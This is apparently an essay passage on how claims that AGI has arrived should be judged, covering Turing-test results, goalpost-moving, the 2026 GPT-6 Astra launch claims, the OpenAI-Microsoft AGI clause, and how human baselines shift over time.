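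The table gives some reason to think that the public was right to be unimpressed. Instructions to play a character doubled GPT-4.5's score, but they didn't change what it knew and can't have doubled its intelligence. ELIZA, which mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, fooled judges in almost a quarter of its games. Success in a five-minute test seems to depend heavily on how well a system imitates a person making small talk.

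### Retreat or correction

Critics who drop a test after a machine passes it may be protecting human status. Tesler thought so, and Chen and colleagues also see sceptics as retreating from one test to the next. But each success may instead show that the test was a poor indicator of what people wanted to detect. It would then be reasonable to drop the test, just as it is reasonable for a doctor to stop relying on a blood test that comes out positive in healthy patients.

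Both explanations predict that people will drop the test, so to tell which is right we have to look at what else the machine can do. A machine that passes a poor test may lack the abilities that usually go with passing, as Deep Blue did. People who are protecting their status will drop the test even when the machine has those abilities. By this standard GPT-4.5 is a mixed case. It could translate, write programs and explain chemistry, which Turing would surely have counted in its favour, but it couldn't learn a job over several months as an ordinary employee does.

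Criteria fixed in advance give better evidence, because nobody can adjust them to exclude a particular machine. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews every contestant for two hours. When GPT-4.5 took a Turing test in 2025, the conversations lasted five minutes. Someone who first objected to that length then may have been making an excuse, but Kapor, who bet against the machines, could object without suspicion because he had agreed to two-hour interviews in 2002.

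Another check is to apply a critic's standard to people. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than us and would have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. This may be a good research goal, but no human meets it, so failing to meet it doesn't put a machine below the human level. To learn whether Bach had raised his standard in response to recent models, we would also need to know what he required before they existed.

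There is some experimental evidence that news about machines changes people's standards. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin had some participants read about advances in AI and others read about something else. Those who read about AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. Nobody had shown them a flaw in any test, so the result supports the idea that people defend their status. But the ratings were about what makes us human, and a person could come to see kindness as more essential to being human without changing their mind about intelligence.

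The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers a different explanation, which doesn't require anyone to have moved the standard. He argues that definitions blur as one gets close to the thing defined. On a map at a scale of one to a million, a border half a millimetre wide looks sharp, but it covers 500 metres of ground. Similarly, when the best programs could only play chess, they failed every definition of AGI, so nobody had to decide whether a system could qualify if it forgot each conversation or needed a person to check one result in twenty. Current systems meet some definitions and fail others. A critic who says "that isn't what I meant" may be sincere, because thirty years ago the definition didn't need to be so exact.

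### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had been even vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

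Jensen Huang then announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already declared it in March, citing the popularity of AI agents. In August he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI was already here for certain tasks. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra, so Huang has an obvious interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false.

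OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and has its own test of such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials omitted GDPval. The company therefore welcomed people to the AGI era without the evidence closest to its own definition, though the omission doesn't mean that Astra did badly.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which publishes research on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. These ranged from Turing's game and Nilsson's employment test to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also acknowledged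 that the field has no generally accepted test.

Astra's results varied widely between tests. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Alongside the ARC-AGI-3 scores, AGI Society cites ARC Prize's warning that a perfect result there would not prove AGI. For Turing's game, AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

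It is also unclear which system the comparison describes. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. Outside experts had not yet examined it when the AGI Society made its comparison. Even a correct proof would not show that Astra could have found it. Someone who combines the best results of several models may be crediting one general system with abilities that no single model has.

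### The Marcus and Brundage test

Gary Marcus answered Huang with criteria that already existed. In December 2024 Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a bet about which of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
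4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
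10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regarded success at eight or more of the tasks on their list as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They published the list twenty months before Astra's release, so Marcus can't have designed it to exclude Astra.

Fixing a list of tasks in advance doesn't ensure that it sets the right standard. A machine can pass this test by completing eight of the ten tasks, but three of the ten require prize-winning work, so it must do at least one thing that hardly anyone alive can do. This is a reasonable test of superhuman breadth, but a typical educated adult would fail it badly.

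Fixing the wording does not remove the need for judgement either. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely as important as many discoveries that have won a Nobel Prize, but there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and Alpöge guided the search. The AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP fit the condition about human help better. But Marcus and Brundage had no reason in 2024 to settle whether such proofs count as "scientific discoveries", much as we would expect from Irving's argument.

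### Who gains from moving the line

Musser points out that the field used to respond to each advance by redrawing the boundary between machines and people to keep them apart, but the leading AI companies have lately tried to remove it. A company that has raised money by promising AGI has an interest in doing so, because it looks successful if people believe that AGI has arrived. Sceptics may have an interest too, since a critic who has spent years predicting failure looks better if the standard is high. An unexplained change therefore deserves suspicion whether the standard rises or falls.

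For several years the standard for AGI also had legal consequences. Under terms OpenAI published in October (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and OpenAI had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until an independent panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. If that share were a fifth and OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, verification one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI would have gained from a low standard and Microsoft from a high one, which is presumably why they agreed to let outsiders judge.

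The published terms did not explain how the panel would decide. The Information reported in December 2024 that an earlier agreement had defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That definition would have avoided the problem because accountants can measure profit, but the figure has almost nothing to do with human ability. A brilliant system with cheap competitors might never earn that much, while a narrow one that chose advertisements well might.

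The companies removed the incentive in April 2026. Under the new terms, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads this as the end of the "until AGI" clause. When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have led to an expert review, with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at stake, but by September 2026 a declaration required no evidence.

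### How people's own performance changes

Machines have made people better at Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each player's actual move and after the program's preferred move, and counted a smaller gap as a better decision. The quality of professional moves rose significantly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than the new moves of earlier decades.

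A program's judgement might favour players who have studied similar programs. This is a smaller worry in Go than in essay writing, because the programs win. Choi, Kang and colleagues found a similar improvement when they compared nearly 750,000 professional moves from before and after the public release of a strong Go program. The gains were largest early in the game, when players have the most possibilities to consider and can most easily use openings learned from a machine.

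Ordinary ratings would hide much of this improvement. A Go or chess rating depends on results against other people, so if every professional improves equally, nobody's rating rises. A machine that beat the world's best player in 2016 might beat the best player of 2021 by a smaller margin, even though both players had the same rating.

In medicine, working with machines may have the opposite effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that began using AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A doctor's detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

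| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by six percentage points (95 per cent interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors who get used to a highlighted screen may search less carefully when the highlights are missing. But the study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose by 74 per cent, from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months before. That difference could be due to chance, but we would not expect it if lost skill were the only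 change. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all without it, would be more convincing.

Human scores also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that average scores had risen by about 0.28 IQ points a year. Over fifty years that is 14 points, nearly one standard deviation (15 points). Someone with an average score at the end of that period would have outscored about 82 per cent of people at the beginning, so matching the average person was a much easier target for a machine fifty years earlier.

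The rise in scores need not continue. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that scores among Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. The same pattern appeared among brothers, which points to changes in upbringing, schooling or other surroundings rather than in which families had children. Wicherts and colleagues (2004) also found that intelligence tests were not measurement invariant across generations, so it is doubtful that scores mean the same thing in every decade. Sühr and colleagues raise the same problem about giving human tests to machines. People may have become more familiar with abstract puzzles without becoming more intelligent to the same extent.

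These changes are small compared with recent progress in machines. If a system doubles its efficiency every few months, a human gain of 0.28 IQ points a year hardly affects the date when it passes people. Human change matters more when people and machines perform at similar levels, as in forecasting or reading medical images, because a difference of a few percentage points in the human baseline can change which of them scores higher.

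### People alone or with machines

The Polish figures show that a machine's relative performance depends on whether it is compared with people alone or people using machines. A fully automatic system that found adenomas in 24 per cent of similar patients would do worse than the doctors did before AI arrived, better than the same doctors working unaided afterwards, and worse than those doctors working with AI. All three comparisons would be correct, so a company could advertise the most favourable one.

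A hospital deciding whether to replace its doctors with machines needs to compare the machines with doctors using the tools they would otherwise have, which now include AI. A historian asking when machines overtook human ability needs to compare them with people working without AI, preferably people who have never trained with it, because better machines also raise the scores of people who use them. In chess, people using a program can hardly do better than defer to it, so the historian would learn almost nothing by comparing them with the program. In Go, it is becoming hard to find professionals who have never studied a program's moves.

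Unaided performance matters even where nobody intends to work unaided, because systems fail and somebody has to notice when a machine is wrong. If doctors lose that ability, patients become less safe. A hospital therefore needs to keep its doctors' results from before it adopted AI and regularly test its doctors without it.

For most purposes, a human baseline needs a date and a list of permitted tools. "Better than professional translators" could mean better than translators in 2015 who used dictionaries, or better than translators in 2026 who correct a machine's draft. The second group may produce better translations even if, without the machine, its members would do worse than the first.

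### Declaring the standard first

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a proposal from June 2026, argues that nobody can properly judge a claim that AGI has arrived until its supporters specify the definition, the group of people it refers to, the set of tasks, and the rule for certifying success. The paper illustrates the problem with the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. It applies five kinds of definition to that claim, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

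| What the definition measures | Verdict on the systems of 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of paid work | undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers widely |
| Position on the grid of Morris and colleagues | "Emerging", below the level usually meant by AGI |
| Profile of human mental abilities | not AGI, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
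| Efficiency in learning new skills | not AGI |

Newer models would change some of the verdicts, but the definitions would still disagree even with complete evidence about the models. The phrase "well-educated adult" seems to identify the reference population, but it doesn't specify whether a machine must beat that adult at many tasks or match the adult's whole range of abilities.

Supporters of the claim can reply that the strict definitions themselves move the goalposts. They can ask why a system that can do most of the work educated adults are paid to do should also need a human kind of memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another. People should make that argument openly and declare their interests. The paper therefore also examines who wrote each definition, who gains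 from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules.

The proposal has had little testing. Its author alone chose and scored the definitions, so nobody knows whether other people would reach the same judgements. It also can't make people agree about what matters, and a company could declare a definition it already knows its model meets. Publishing the definition before testing the model, as Kurzweil and Kapor did with their bet, would partly address this last weakness.

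Under this rule, Brockman and Huang would have had to replace "AGI" with a narrower claim about Astra. They might have said, for example, that Astra working alone does better on a set of 200 tasks than the median American paralegal of 2025 working with ordinary office software but no AI. An outside body would have chosen the tasks before the release and graded the work without knowing who had done it. Readers could dispute the choice of paralegals or tasks, but they would know what result would prove the claim wrong.
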